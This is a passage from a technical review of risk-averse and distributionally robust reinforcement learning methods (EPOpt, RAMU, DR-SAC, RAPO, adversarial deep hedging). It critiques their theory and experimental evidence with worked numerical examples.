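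EPOpt's formal objective ranks simulators by the policy's average performance in each, but its algorithm ranks individual runs. Suppose a light and a heavy robot are equally likely. The light robot's runs cost 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the heavy robot's runs always cost 6. At α = 1/2, the worse half of the simulators is the heavy robot, with an average cost of 6. The worse half of the runs consists of the light robot's bad runs and half of the heavy robot's runs, with an average cost of 8. The average over the worst runs can never be lower than the average over the worst simulators, because every reweighting of simulators is also a reweighting of runs with the same density ratios. The guarantee therefore still holds, but some of the policy's caution goes into avoiding bad luck within a simulator. The two rankings are probably close for the hopper, where only the starting position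 and the policy's own random actions vary within a simulator.

EPOpt also follows the gradient of CVaR only approximately. The correct weight for a run in the tail is its loss minus the loss at the tail's edge. EPOpt instead subtracts a prediction fitted to the tail runs, which is roughly their average loss. If the edge is 3 and three runs in the tail have losses of 4, 6 and 8, the correct weights are 1, 3 and 5, but subtracting the average gives −2, 0 and 2. The algorithm then makes the run with a loss of 4 more likely, although the exact gradient would make it less likely. Subtracting nothing worked much worse, however, and performance fell quickly.

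Setting α = 0.1 covers fleets in which no kind of robot is more than 10 times as common as in training. If a fleet's masses are spread evenly between 3 and 9, the lightest and heaviest robots are about 4.4 times as common as in training, which is within the limit. But density ratios multiply across parameters, just as they do across time steps. If ground friction is also spread evenly over its whole range, robots at the extremes of both are about 19.5 times as common, and the fleet lies outside the envelope. An engineer who adds uncertain parameters therefore needs a smaller α to keep the same protection on each.

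In the torso-mass test, policies trained at a single mass failed at other masses. The EPOpt policy stayed stable at nearly every mass and earned almost as much reward as policies trained for that particular mass. But EPOpt both trained on many masses and concentrated on the worst runs, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### Variety and caution

Results in the appendix separate the effect of varying the simulator from the effect of training on only the worst runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained one policy in a single simulator with average parameters, one on all the runs from the varied simulators, and others on only the worst of those runs. They tested every policy on a grid of parameters. In this table, higher numbers are better, except for the standard deviation.

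| Training | Average reward | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied simulators, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

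Training on many simulators raised the average reward by 1,514, and concentrating on the worst tenth (α = 0.1) then lowered it by 161, or 5%. The first step also raised the 10th percentile by 940, and the second raised it by another 1,494, about three fifths of the total gain.

A reward above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward to the end of the run without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on the plain average over simulators fell in more than a quarter of the tests, while the policy trained with α = 0.1 fell in between 5% and 10%. This is good evidence that the risk measure itself helped, because both policies trained on the same distribution of simulators.

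The pattern has two exceptions. The 10th percentile was lower at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, and lower at 0.05 than at 0.1. The first may be due to chance, since the table has no error bars. The second may occur because only 12 of the 240 runs contribute to each update at α = 0.05.

### A mass that training never varied

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy in simulators that varied friction, damping and inertia but all had a torso mass of 6, then tested it at other masses. These masses have probability zero in training, so the guarantee does not apply to them at any α. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass.

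A likely reason is that a heavier torso disturbs the hopper in some of the same ways as a change in friction or damping, so a policy that can recover from one can often recover from the other. The comparison policy trained in a single simulator, and the experiment had no control trained on the plain average over the varied simulators. The experiment therefore shows that training on an incomplete family of simulators can help with an error outside that family, but not whether concentrating on the worst runs contributed.

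EPOpt can also use data from the target robot to improve the family. After each run on the target, it draws many candidate sets of parameters, weights each by how plausible it was beforehand and how probable it makes the observed motion, and fits a new normal distribution to the weighted sets. In one test, the target was another simulator whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. EPOpt found a policy with a reward above 2,500 after five runs on the target and a good one after eleven. Ordinary training from a randomly initialized policy would have needed more than 20,000 runs.

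The engineer does not need to raise α as data accumulate, because the simulators become more alike and performance on the worst tenth approaches the average. This works well when the family varies the right parameters. If a loose joint causes the error but only mass and friction vary, the method will select the mass and friction that best reproduce the effect of a loose joint. With enough data, the distribution over simulators will concentrate on those values, leaving the adversary almost nothing to reweight.

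### Perturbing the next state

EPOpt requires a simulator with adjustable physics. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, a method without this requirement. RAMU collects data in a single environment, which could be the real robot, and creates the family of models by altering the recorded transitions.

RAMU places a distribution μ over next-state distributions m at every state and action. For a policy π, let Q(s, a) be the risk-adjusted cost of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let V(s′) be the average of Q over the actions that π may take in s′. Then

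Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ over m of [ Σ m(s′)V(s′) ].

The method takes an ordinary average over the randomness within each model and applies the risk measure ρ only to the differences between models. It uses coherent distortion measures, which replace probabilities with inflated ones.

The equivalence theorem applies the representation theorem to this equation one state and action at a time. The risk measure becomes a maximum over reweighted distributions ν of models, and

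Σ ν(m) [ Σ m(s′)V(s′) ] = Σ p_ν(s′)V(s′), where p_ν(s′) = Σ ν(m)m(s′).

A weighted mixture of models is thus a single next-state distribution. The equation becomes the robust Bellman equation, with these mixtures as the ambiguity set, and repeated updates converge as before. Because the adversary chooses separately at every state and action, the set is rectangular, and solving the equation gives the worst case over all combinations of the adversary's choices. RAMU's adversary can change the error from step to step, whereas EPOpt's chooses simulators once per run, so a torso that starts heavy stays heavy until the run ends.

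RAMU is a method for safe reinforcement learning, where a policy has to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost within a limit. It learns one Q-function for the reward and another for the safety cost, and sorts the models separately for each. The adversary that lowers the reward may therefore use different models from the one that raises the safety cost.

In the experiments, each update of Q proceeds as follows:

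1. Take a recorded transition from s to s′ and make five perturbed copies of s′.
2. In each copy, multiply the change in every coordinate of the state by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Calculate the remaining cost predicted from each copy and sort the five results from worst to best.
4. Average them with weights of about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.
5. Move the prediction for s and a towards the cost of the step plus γ times that average.

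The i-th weight is g(i/5) − g((i − 1)/5), where g is the distortion function of the Wang transform with λ = 0.75. In the dual description, the adversary can raise the probability of the worst tenth of perturbations to about 0.30. The algorithm doesn't have to search for a worst distribution, because sorting the outcomes determines which ones get the most weight.

The perturbations miss some small errors. They multiply the observed change, so a joint that stays still in the recorded transition stays still in all five copies. They also never reverse a movement. If the training environment tips the robot to the right but the real robot tips to the left, the real transition lies outside the ambiguity set, however small the movement.

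### What the estimator computes when transitions are random

The theorem averages over random outcomes first and then applies the risk measure to the models. The algorithm works in the opposite order, because it perturbs one observed next state at a time. The order can change the score only when transitions are random.

Suppose a gust moves a robot one metre to the left or right with equal probability, and the remaining cost is 20 plus 10 for every metre to the right. One of two equally likely models shrinks every movement by 20%, and the other enlarges it by 20%. The average movement is zero in both models, so each gives an average cost of 20, and any coherent risk measure applied to these two averages also gives 20.

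Applying CVaR at α = 1/2 after each observed gust selects the worse of the two models' costs. After a gust to the right, the models give costs of 28 and 32, so CVaR is 32. After a gust to the left, they give 12 and 8, so CVaR is 12. Training with squared error averages the targets for the same state and action, so the prediction settles at (32 + 12)/2 = 22. This is 2 more than either model's average cost of 20, because the adversary can choose the model after the gust.

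This error always has the same direction because, by subadditivity, the average of the risks after each gust is at least the risk of the average cost. With enough perturbations per transition, the algorithm therefore solves a more cautious problem than the one in the theorem, and its score is still an upper bound for the original ambiguity set. This problem is less cautious than applying CVaR to the gusts and the models together, which would give (28 + 32)/2 = 30.

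The policy's own randomness causes a similar error even when the physics is deterministic. The algorithm samples one next action for each perturbed state and sorts the resulting costs. A copy can therefore rank as worst because of an unlucky action, even though the theorem averages over actions before comparing models.

Using only five copies has the opposite effect and lowers the score. If the perturbed costs followed a normal distribution, the Wang transform at λ = 0.75 would give a score 0.75 standard deviations above the average. The weighted average of five sorted samples is only about 0.54 standard deviations above it, because five samples seldom reach far into the tail. Queeney and Benosman found no meaningful improvement with more copies. Their consistency result holds as the number of models grows, but it assumes that the average cost under each model is known exactly. The result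 does not carry over when a single sample replaces that average, because sorting is not linear.

These errors probably matter little in the published experiments, because the simulated physics is likely to be nearly deterministic. They would matter more on real hardware, where sensor noise and irregular floors affect the recorded transitions. Real hardware is also where RAMU is most useful, because it doesn't need an adjustable simulator.

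### How much came from risk aversion?

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged walker walk or run, and making a four-legged robot walk or run. Each run lasts 1,000 steps. A step has a safety cost of 1 if, for example, a joint moves too fast, and the total for a run must not exceed 100. For each method and task, they trained five policies from different random seeds for one million steps each, then ran each policy ten times in every test environment.

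The tests changed the length of the pole by up to 25%, the length of the walker's torso from 0.30 to between 0.10 and 0.50, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. One version of domain randomisation trained on the middle half of these ranges. Another varied a different parameter from the tests, either the pole's mass or the friction of the ground. The adversarial method trained a second policy that occasionally took over the robot's actions. The table shows reward and safety cost relative to standard training.

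| Training | Tests within the safety budget | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

RAMU with the Wang transform raised the share of safe tests by 29 percentage points over standard training. Averaging over the distribution of models accounted for 23 of those points, and risk aversion for the other 6. This averaging is ordinary training with extra noise in the next state. It involves no caution in the sense of the duality, because its ambiguity set contains a single distribution.

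Risk aversion accounted for a somewhat larger share of the reduction in safety cost. Averaging over models reduced the cost by 0.33, and the Wang transform reduced it by a further 0.16, about a third of the total reduction. The contribution of risk aversion was larger still at the 10th percentile in EPOpt. A method that trains on bad cases will usually look better on a measure that concentrates on them.

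The 6-point difference is also uncertain. Each method produced only 25 policies across the five tasks, so a change in one or two policies from failing every test to passing every test would shift the result by about 6 points. The 23-point difference is harder to attribute to chance.

Choosing the right parameter to randomise made more difference than choosing a cautious risk measure. Domain randomisation was safe in 76% of tests when it varied the parameter that the tests changed and in 55% when it varied another one. With the right parameter, it also earned the highest reward. RAMU used no knowledge of the tests and still did better than domain randomisation with the wrong parameter, which is an advantage for an engineer who does not know what will change. The study did not apply a risk measure to the randomised parameters, which EPOpt does, so its results leave open whether this would have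 raised the 76%.

The remaining gain may also come from a safety margin. Standard training does little to push the safety cost far below the budget of 100, so a policy can sit just inside the budget in the training environment and exceed it after a small change. The Wang transform overstates the predicted safety cost, which forces the policy to leave a margin. An engineer could create a margin more simply by training the standard method with a lower budget, such as 60, but none of the six methods does this. Without such a control, the experiment shows that RAMU's margin helps, but not that choosing it through a risk measure over models is better than choosing it by hand.

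In the two running tasks, larger perturbations made the policies safer but reduced their rewards. Queeney and Benosman chose an average change of 10% because it improved safety without a meaningful loss of reward. The equivalence theorem does not guarantee that the ambiguity set includes a walker with a longer torso. A longer torso can change some movements by more than 20% or reverse them, so the tests are evidence only that the training helps, not that the theorem covers such a walker.

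### Learning the family from data

An engineer can also estimate the distribution over models from data. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the counts into a distribution over transition probabilities, which starts wide and narrows as the counts grow. An inner risk measure covers the randomness of outcomes under each candidate model, and an outer one covers the differences between models.

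In the coin-toss problem, an agent sees the number of heads in ten tosses and bets on whether the next ten will produce more or fewer. The coins showed heads with probability 0.6 in training and between 0.3 and 0.9 in the tests. In the inventory problem, a shop chooses its stock before it knows the day's demand, and the tests made either high or low demand more common. The outer measure was either the plain average or CVaR at α = 0.6, which is the average over the worst 60% of candidate models. Each policy's score was its worst result among the test environments, averaged over 50 repetitions.

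CVaR over the models led to lower costs than the plain average in both problems. However, the methods differed little when the coin's probability changed a lot, and when it changed only slightly, the policy that was best in training was hard to outperform.

This method is also hard to treat as protection against a changed environment, because its distribution over models represents uncertainty about the training environment, which disappears with enough data. For example, if a coin shows heads with probability 0.6, then after 100 tosses the distribution over its true probability has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and CVaR at α = 0.6 shifts the probability by about 0.03 in the unfavorable direction. After 10,000 tosses the shift is about 0.003. If the coin in the next environment has a probability of 0.7, more data from the first coin narrows the distribution without covering the new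 coin any better.

The paper proves the corresponding result for the whole algorithm. The algorithm's estimated cost converges to near the best achievable in the training environment, whether the outer measure is CVaR or the average. The paper suggests stopping early to preserve robustness. This may work, but the remaining uncertainty then depends on how much data the engineer collected, which need not be related to how much the environment will change. RAMU avoids this problem because its perturbations stay the same size throughout training.

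Unlike in the two artificial problems, training on CVaR over models did worse than training on the average over models in a test on market data. The policies hedged one-year options on two Chinese stock indices through monthly trades. The policy trained on the average lost about 96 yuan on one index and 99 on the other, compared with 401 and 190 for the policy trained on CVaR and 455 and 253 for a conventional trading rule. This is weak evidence against CVaR, because each index supplies only one sequence of prices, both sequences cover nearly the same year, and a cautious policy should be expected to do worse than a neutral one in many years. But the test also gives no evidence that CVaR over models helps outside the artificial problems.

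In the inventory problem, the policy with the best average outcome under known demand probabilities restocks to 8 units when the stock is at 2 or below. Under the inner CVaR at α = 0.5, the best policy restocks at 4 or below, still up to 8. A method that guards against a Kullback-Leibler ball also restocks at 4 or below, but only up to 7. The inner CVaR also gives a robust MDP, in which an adversary may double the probability of any level of demand. The two policies therefore differ because their ambiguity sets have different shapes and sizes, although the researchers present the contrast as one between sensitivity to risk and robustness. One cannot tell from the policies whether the engineer was averse to risk or doubted the demand probabilities.

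### When every simulator lacks the same physics

A family of simulators can be large and still contain no useful alternative. Evidence of this comes from genetic circuits, sets of engineered genes that make a cell compute a logical function. A designer selects a circuit's parts, called gates, from a library of measured gates. Many selections compute the right function but differ in how clearly they separate "on" from "off" and in how much they slow the cell's growth.

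*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measures how much a designer loses by choosing circuits with a low-compute simulator instead of more detailed reference models. The low-compute simulator calculates a circuit's average output once it has settled. One reference also includes variation between cells, and another calculates the burden on growth. The study scored all 21,362 designs in a restricted space that covers five gate libraries and three organisms. Regret is 0 if the low-compute simulator selects the design that the reference ranks best and 1 if it selects the one ranked worst.

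With growth burden as the reference, every library had positive regret. The low-compute simulator does not represent burden, and the correlations between its ranking of the gates and the burden ranking were between −0.26 and 0.26. In the yeast library, the average regret was 0.80 with growth burden as the reference and 0.11 with the reference that includes variation between cells.

Flynn then replaced the fast simulator's single score with cautious scores over an ensemble, a collection of copies of the simulator with different parameter values. These scores used CVaR, mean and variance together, or a Wasserstein ball. Of the 608 selections made this way, 61 had lower regret than selections made with the single score, 137 had higher regret and 410 had the same regret. The selections came from a complete list of designs, so a poor search algorithm cannot explain this result.

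The ensemble failed because it varied the parameters of a simulator that lacked the relevant physics. Reweighting the members cannot add an effect, such as growth burden, that none of them includes. A risk measure over the ensemble could help only if the members disagreed most about the designs whose scores were most wrong. Their spread was nearly unrelated to the true shortfall, with a median absolute correlation of 0.094 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

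For the references that include variation between cells, the fast simulator ranked the gates fairly well, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.89. Its top-ranked design was often a reasonable choice, so moving away from it because of a penalty almost unrelated to the real error would usually lead to a worse design.

The size of the ensemble caused a separate problem in a second experiment, where search algorithms looked for good designs on a limited computing budget. One of the cautious scores was CVaR at α = 0.05 over eight members. Each member has probability 0.125, so the worst 5% always lies within the worst member. High scores are good here, so a design's CVaR is the lowest of its eight scores, and every α up to 0.125 gives the same result. CVaR at 0.05 includes a second member only when the ensemble has more than 20.

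Cautious scores did worse than the ordinary low-compute score in three of the experiment's four cases. The largest loss was in the yeast library with variation between cells as the reference. On a scale where 0 is the low-compute simulator's top-ranked design and 1 is the best design, the eight-member CVaR scored −3.50 and the ordinary low-compute score −0.72. In the one case where caution appeared to help, Flynn attributes most of the gain to averaging over the ensemble instead of using a single simulator. Variety also contributed more than risk aversion in RAMU's tests.

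These findings do not transfer directly to robots. The algorithm selects a fixed design, whereas a walking policy can correct its motion after an unexpected disturbance. This may explain why the hopper policy worked with masses that its family of simulators did not include. The growth burden is also partly a different objective from the one the low-compute simulator evaluates, and a risk measure over models cannot add a term that is missing from the objective.

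The reference is calculated from laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody built the complete circuits to check the results. The main list also includes each combination of gates in only one order. In eight groups of designs where Flynn checked every order, the regret stayed positive but changed by 0.27 on average. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

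A simple alternative worked better than caution. It used about a third of the computing budget to rescore the low-compute simulator's best designs with the reference model, then chose the best of those. Across 360 cases, average regret was 0.016 above the lowest achievable, compared with 0.305 for the low-compute simulator alone. Flynn chose the share of the budget using the same cases, so the 0.016 figure is probably somewhat optimistic. For a robot, the equivalent is to train several policies in simulation and use the available hardware time to test the best few, which can reveal an error that all the simulators share.

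## Training against an explicit adversary

Someone who distrusts the simulator can start from an ambiguity set and train the policy on the worst distribution in it. That distribution changes as the policy improves. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, finding it takes only a search over a single number, so training doesn't need a second program to search over distributions.

### Solving the adversary's problem with one number

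A robot takes action a in state s, and V(s′) is the worst-case cost still to come from the next state. An adversary that may choose any next-state distribution p within divergence δ of the simulator's solves

maximise Σ p(s′)V(s′), subject to KL(p‖P) ≤ δ.

This problem has one unknown for every possible next state, but the earlier derivation of EVaR's envelope reduces it to a single unknown, θ. With δ = −log α, the ball is that envelope, so the worst-case average equals the lowest value over θ > 0 of the dual bound

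(1/θ)(log E_P[e^(θV(s′))] + δ).

The slope of this bound is (KL(p_θ‖P) − δ)/θ², where p_θ is P with each probability multiplied by e^(θV(s′)) and then rescaled to sum to 1. KL(p_θ‖P) rises with θ, so bisection quickly finds the θ at which it equals δ, unless the ball is large enough for the adversary to make the worst state certain.

A policy trained against a Kullback-Leibler ball at every step therefore minimises nested EVaR, and the training program uses a weighted average in place of an explicit adversary.

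Even a small δ lets the adversary change the transition probabilities substantially. If two next states are equally likely and have remaining costs of 10 and 20, a radius of δ = 0.2 lets the adversary raise the probability of the worse one to about 0.81. The average cost then rises from 15 to 18.05, at θ ≈ 0.142.

### DR-SAC

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network to predict costs and another to choose actions, with a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random. DR-SAC learns only from a fixed set of a million recorded transitions per task.

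The formula takes the logarithm of an average, so it needs several next states for the same state and action. Recorded data rarely provide them when states vary continuously, because the same state and action almost never appear twice. With only one next state, the bound is V(s′) + δ/θ, which falls to V(s′) as θ grows, and all the caution disappears. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into plausible next states, and apply the formula to a batch of its samples.

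The other difficulty is speed, since every state and action has its own θ. Solving for each θ separately took 260 minutes on a simple pendulum task. Cui and colleagues train one network to predict θ for all states and actions, which took 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.7 for plain SAC. The resulting policy was about as robust as the one trained by solving for each θ separately.

They tested five simulated tasks. In this table, α is the level at which EVaR has the same ball as its envelope.

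| Task | δ | α | Change in the test | DR-SAC compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.5 | 0.61 | Length changed by 20% | 35% better |
| Pole on a cart | 0.75 | 0.47 | Sensor noise of 0.2 or 0.3 | Over 75% more reward |
| Lunar lander | 0.25 | 0.78 | Engine power cut by 30% | 9.8 times the reward |
| Two-joint arm | 0.2 | 0.82 | Stronger joint damping | Ahead |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.2 | 0.82 | Rear joint damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300, against below 5,950 |

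The factor of 9.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a ratio of rewards depends on where zero is set. Rewards of 196 and 20 have a ratio of 9.8, but adding 100 to both would reduce it to about 2.5. The result with a 20% change in engine power is easier to interpret. DR-SAC earned about 240, the same as in the unchanged task, while every other method earned less than 180.

It is less clear that the Kullback-Leibler ball produced these gains. The pendulum, the cart, the arm and the running robot all follow deterministic equations of motion. In a deterministic simulator, the ball around P contains only P for every δ, so an exact version of DR-SAC would be identical to SAC. The adversary can reweight outcomes only because the autoencoder's samples differ from each other, and this variation comes from the network, not the physics. In the pendulum task, DR-SAC was more robust than SAC when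 the autoencoder had between 5 and 20 random inputs, out of a tested range of 1 to 50.

The experiments lack a control trained on the plain average over the same generated states, so they do not show how much the reweighting contributes. In RAMU's tests, the averaging accounted for most of the gain. The choice of δ also favours DR-SAC, because Cui and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best overall robustness, apparently in the same changed environments they used for the comparison.

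The comparison with RFQI, an earlier robust algorithm, has a similar problem. RFQI uses a total-variation ball, and in three tasks Cui and colleagues set its radius to the same number as the radius of DR-SAC's Kullback-Leibler ball. At 0.75, the total-variation ball lets the adversary move three quarters of the probability, while the Kullback-Leibler ball lets it move at most about 61%. The difference in training time is more convincing, since RFQI needed 93 minutes for the cart and DR-SAC needed 4.

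### When a learned adversary gives a coherent risk measure

Reweighting a simulator's outcomes cannot add a disturbance that the simulator never generates. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second network learns to apply disturbance forces to a simulated robot. The two networks train in turn, the robot's to raise the reward and the adversary's to lower it. Later methods let the adversary alter the robot's actions or observations instead.

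Such an adversary can correspond to a coherent risk measure. For a fixed policy, each adversary strategy produces a distribution over complete runs, so the permitted strategies together give a fixed set of distributions. The highest average cost over that set satisfies the four axioms. This holds whether the adversary applies forces, alters actions or reweights probabilities. But the measure is generally not law-invariant because, as with a Wasserstein ball, it depends on the costs of runs with pushes that have probability zero in the simulator.

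The correspondence with coherent risk measures requires a fixed limit on the adversary's force, independent of the costs. If the force is instead unlimited but penalized, doubling every cost makes stronger pushes worthwhile, so positive homogeneity fails and the result is at best a convex risk measure.

Coherence also depends on the adversary finding the true maximum, which a neural network may not do. Suppose a push to the left gives policy A a loss of 4 and policy B a loss of 5, while a push to the right gives A a loss of 8 and B a loss of 9. If the adversary finds the push to the right against A but only the push to the left against B, A scores 8 and B scores 5. Policy A has the lower loss under both pushes but gets the worse score, so monotonicity fails. An imperfect adversary's score is also only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it is unsafe to use as a guarantee. The dual formula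 is safer because any θ gives an upper bound, provided the average in the formula is exact.

With a finite sample, the formula loses this advantage. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that the logarithm makes the estimate too optimistic on average. They also explain why an algorithm should not just take the worst of m sampled next states. Putting all the probability on one of m equally likely states gives a divergence of log m, so this choice lies outside the ball unless δ is at least log m, which is about 2.77 for 16 samples.

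### RAPO: reweighting next states and simulators

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, applies exponential weights twice, first to simulators and then to next states. The simulators differ in mass, inertia, friction and motor strength. Simulator m receives a weight proportional to its starting weight times e^(θJ(m)), where J(m) estimates how badly the policy does there, and a budget limits how far the weights may move from their starting values. This is the calculation behind EVaR over simulators, whereas EPOpt used CVaR. RAPO then draws next states from the weighted simulators and applies the scalar formula to them, with a separate budget at every step.

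Kim and Sreenath say the two parts protect against different things, one within a run and the other across models. But each simulator in the walking tasks is deterministic, so the sampled next states differ only because they come from different simulators. Both parts therefore reweight the same ensemble. The first uses the same weights in every state, while the second can favour a heavy robot in one state and a light one in the next.

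The dual formula calculates the worst reweighting of the states it receives, so it gives no weight to a simulator outside the ensemble. Reweighting a light robot and a heavy one also doesn't produce a robot of medium mass. Kim and Sreenath's argument that the formula avoids the blind spots of methods that search over a finite list of environments is therefore too strong.

The score J(m) is another approximation. For each simulator, the algorithm takes one step from a batch of states, then uses a single network, shared by the whole ensemble, to predict the cost that follows. A heavier torso that causes a fall only after many steps may therefore barely change the score.

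A further network, called AdvNet, predicts θ for each state and action. The dual bound is flat at its minimum, so a small error in θ changes the score by only about the square of that error. But the published algorithm corrects each prediction by bisection before using it, so the network does little more than supply a starting point. Its training objective is also odd because, in terms of costs, it pushes θ towards a higher score, whereas the correct θ gives the lowest bound. The network's name may have caused the confusion, because the adversary's maximisation is already complete by the time θ appears. After an exact bisection, the slope is zero, so neither part of the objective gives the network a training signal.

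The main experiment trained a two-legged walker with physical parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values and tested it between 0.5 and 1.5, with five random seeds. RAPO performed about as well as PPO inside the training range and declined much less outside it. Three other simulated robots gave similar results. Kim and Sreenath also removed each part of the method separately and both together. Removing both leaves PPO trained on the plain average over the ensemble, and this version declined most steeply outside the training range. Because it used the same simulators, the comparison supports the claim that exponential weighting helped.

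Removing AdvNet alone also made the policies less robust. That version found θ with a limited number of bisection steps, so its value may have been less accurate. This makes the result weak evidence that a learned adversary adds a separate kind of protection.

In another simulated task, a quadrotor carried a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random forces up to twice as large as in training.

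| Training | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO had by far the lowest error in the changed conditions and lost almost no accuracy in the familiar ones. The errors cover only flights that did not crash, which makes the other methods look better than they were. The crash rates are less certain. With no crashes in 20 flights, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the difference from domain randomisation could be chance. Rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with 20 flights, and the paper does not explain them.

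The load and the cable both lie outside the training range, so the test measures whether training helps under conditions it did not cover. The test also cannot show whether an explicit adversary is better than a risk measure, because EPOpt and RAPO both reweight simulators and differ in the shape of their ambiguity sets, their budgets and much of their training.

### An adversary that moves price paths

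For hedging policies, the gradient itself can serve as the adversary. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, place a Wasserstein ball around a sample of simulated price paths. The distance between two paths is the largest difference between their prices on any day, and the budget limits an average of these distances over the sample. Training repeats these steps:

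1. Calculate how the hedging loss would change if each price on each path moved slightly.
2. Shift every path in the direction that raises its loss, with larger shifts for the paths where the loss rises fastest.
3. Repeat with small steps, and scale the shifts back whenever they exceed the budget.
4. Update the trading network on both the original and the shifted paths.

Training does not need a second network, because the loss has a gradient with respect to prices. For small budgets, He and colleagues prove that a single gradient-based shift in prices comes close to the worst case in the ball. For larger budgets, the search may miss the worst case because the loss is not a concave function of prices.

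In the main market model, volatility varies randomly. The networks minimise CVaR, and the adversary can move both prices and volatilities. With 5,000 training paths, ordinary training gave an average test loss of 6.21 and adversarial training gave 2.86. The worst loss among the separately trained policies fell from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 paths, every method reached a loss of about 1.95.

The test paths came from the same market model as the training paths, so a changed market explains little of the gain at 5,000. A network can fit the peculiarities of a small sample, and the adversary prevents this by moving the paths. He and colleagues also varied the market's parameters by up to 10% and found nearly the same pattern. In robotics, a simulator can produce as many runs as the engineer wants. If more data removes most of the adversary's advantage even after a 10% shift, guarding against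 small movements around each run may not be worth the effort.

They also hedged options on five companies using real prices from 9 March 2020 onwards. One set of training paths came from a market model with fixed parameters, and the other came from the same model with parameters that varied within the range of past estimates. These are the average losses over the five companies.

| Training paths | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
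|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| Varied parameters | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Either remedy alone removed about four fifths of the loss, and adding the other helped very little. When the parameters were already varied, adding adversarial training made results slightly worse for two of the five companies. The adversary seems to have substituted for variety in the simulator, which is useful when nobody knows what to vary. However, the evidence is thin because there is only one price path per company, and all five begin during the same market crash.

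### A risk measure inside an ambiguity set

He and colleagues combine CVaR, which accounts for bad outcomes under each distribution, with the Wasserstein ball, which accounts for uncertainty about the distribution. Their score is the highest CVaR over the ball. It is also coherent, because the adversary first picks a distribution η from the ball and then a distribution from the CVaR envelope around η, which is equivalent to picking one distribution from a single larger set.

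If the outer layer only reweights outcomes, a single risk measure may be able to replace both layers. Let η make no outcome more than 1/b times as likely as under P, and apply CVaR at level α under η. The caps 1/b and 1/α multiply, so the result is exactly CVaR at level αb under P. For the fast gait, α = 0.5 and b = 0.8 give a level of 0.4, at which CVaR is again 6.5.

Two layers are still useful because they separate dislike of falls, which sets α, from distrust of the simulator, which sets b. Once tests confirm that the simulator is accurate, only b should rise. An engineer who had only their product, 0.4, would not know how much less cautious to be.

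A Wasserstein ball adds more, because its distributions can include outcomes that P excludes. Suppose the loss rises by at most L for each unit that an outcome moves, and the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances moved is at most ε. The adversary can then raise the average loss by at most Lε, but it can raise CVaR by up to Lε/α^(1/p) by moving only the worst share α of outcomes, each by ε/α^(1/p). At α = 0.05 and p = 2, CVaR can rise by up to 4.5Lε, so a radius that looks modest for the average can be very cautious for CVaR.

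An engineer can also apply both layers at every step. She scores the cost still to come with a distortion measure and takes the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of that cost. If ρ gives weight w(τ) to VaR_τ, and the distance is the p = 2 version, the worst case is

ρ(Z) + ε √(∫₀¹ w(τ)² dτ).

The adversary shifts each quantile in proportion to its weight, which is optimal by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The extra term does not depend on Z, so with a fixed ε and runs of equal length, the best policy stays the same, as it did for the plain average. The second layer affects the policy only if ε varies with the state or action, or if the engineer measures distance between physical quantities such as payloads or price paths.

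### Hedging in a market that changes

A study from October 2026 lets the adversary both reweight paths and move them. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, give the two operations separate budgets, τ for reweighting and ε for movement. For small budgets, they prove that the worst-case loss is approximately

average loss + ε × sensitivity + √(2τ/φ″(1)) × standard deviation.

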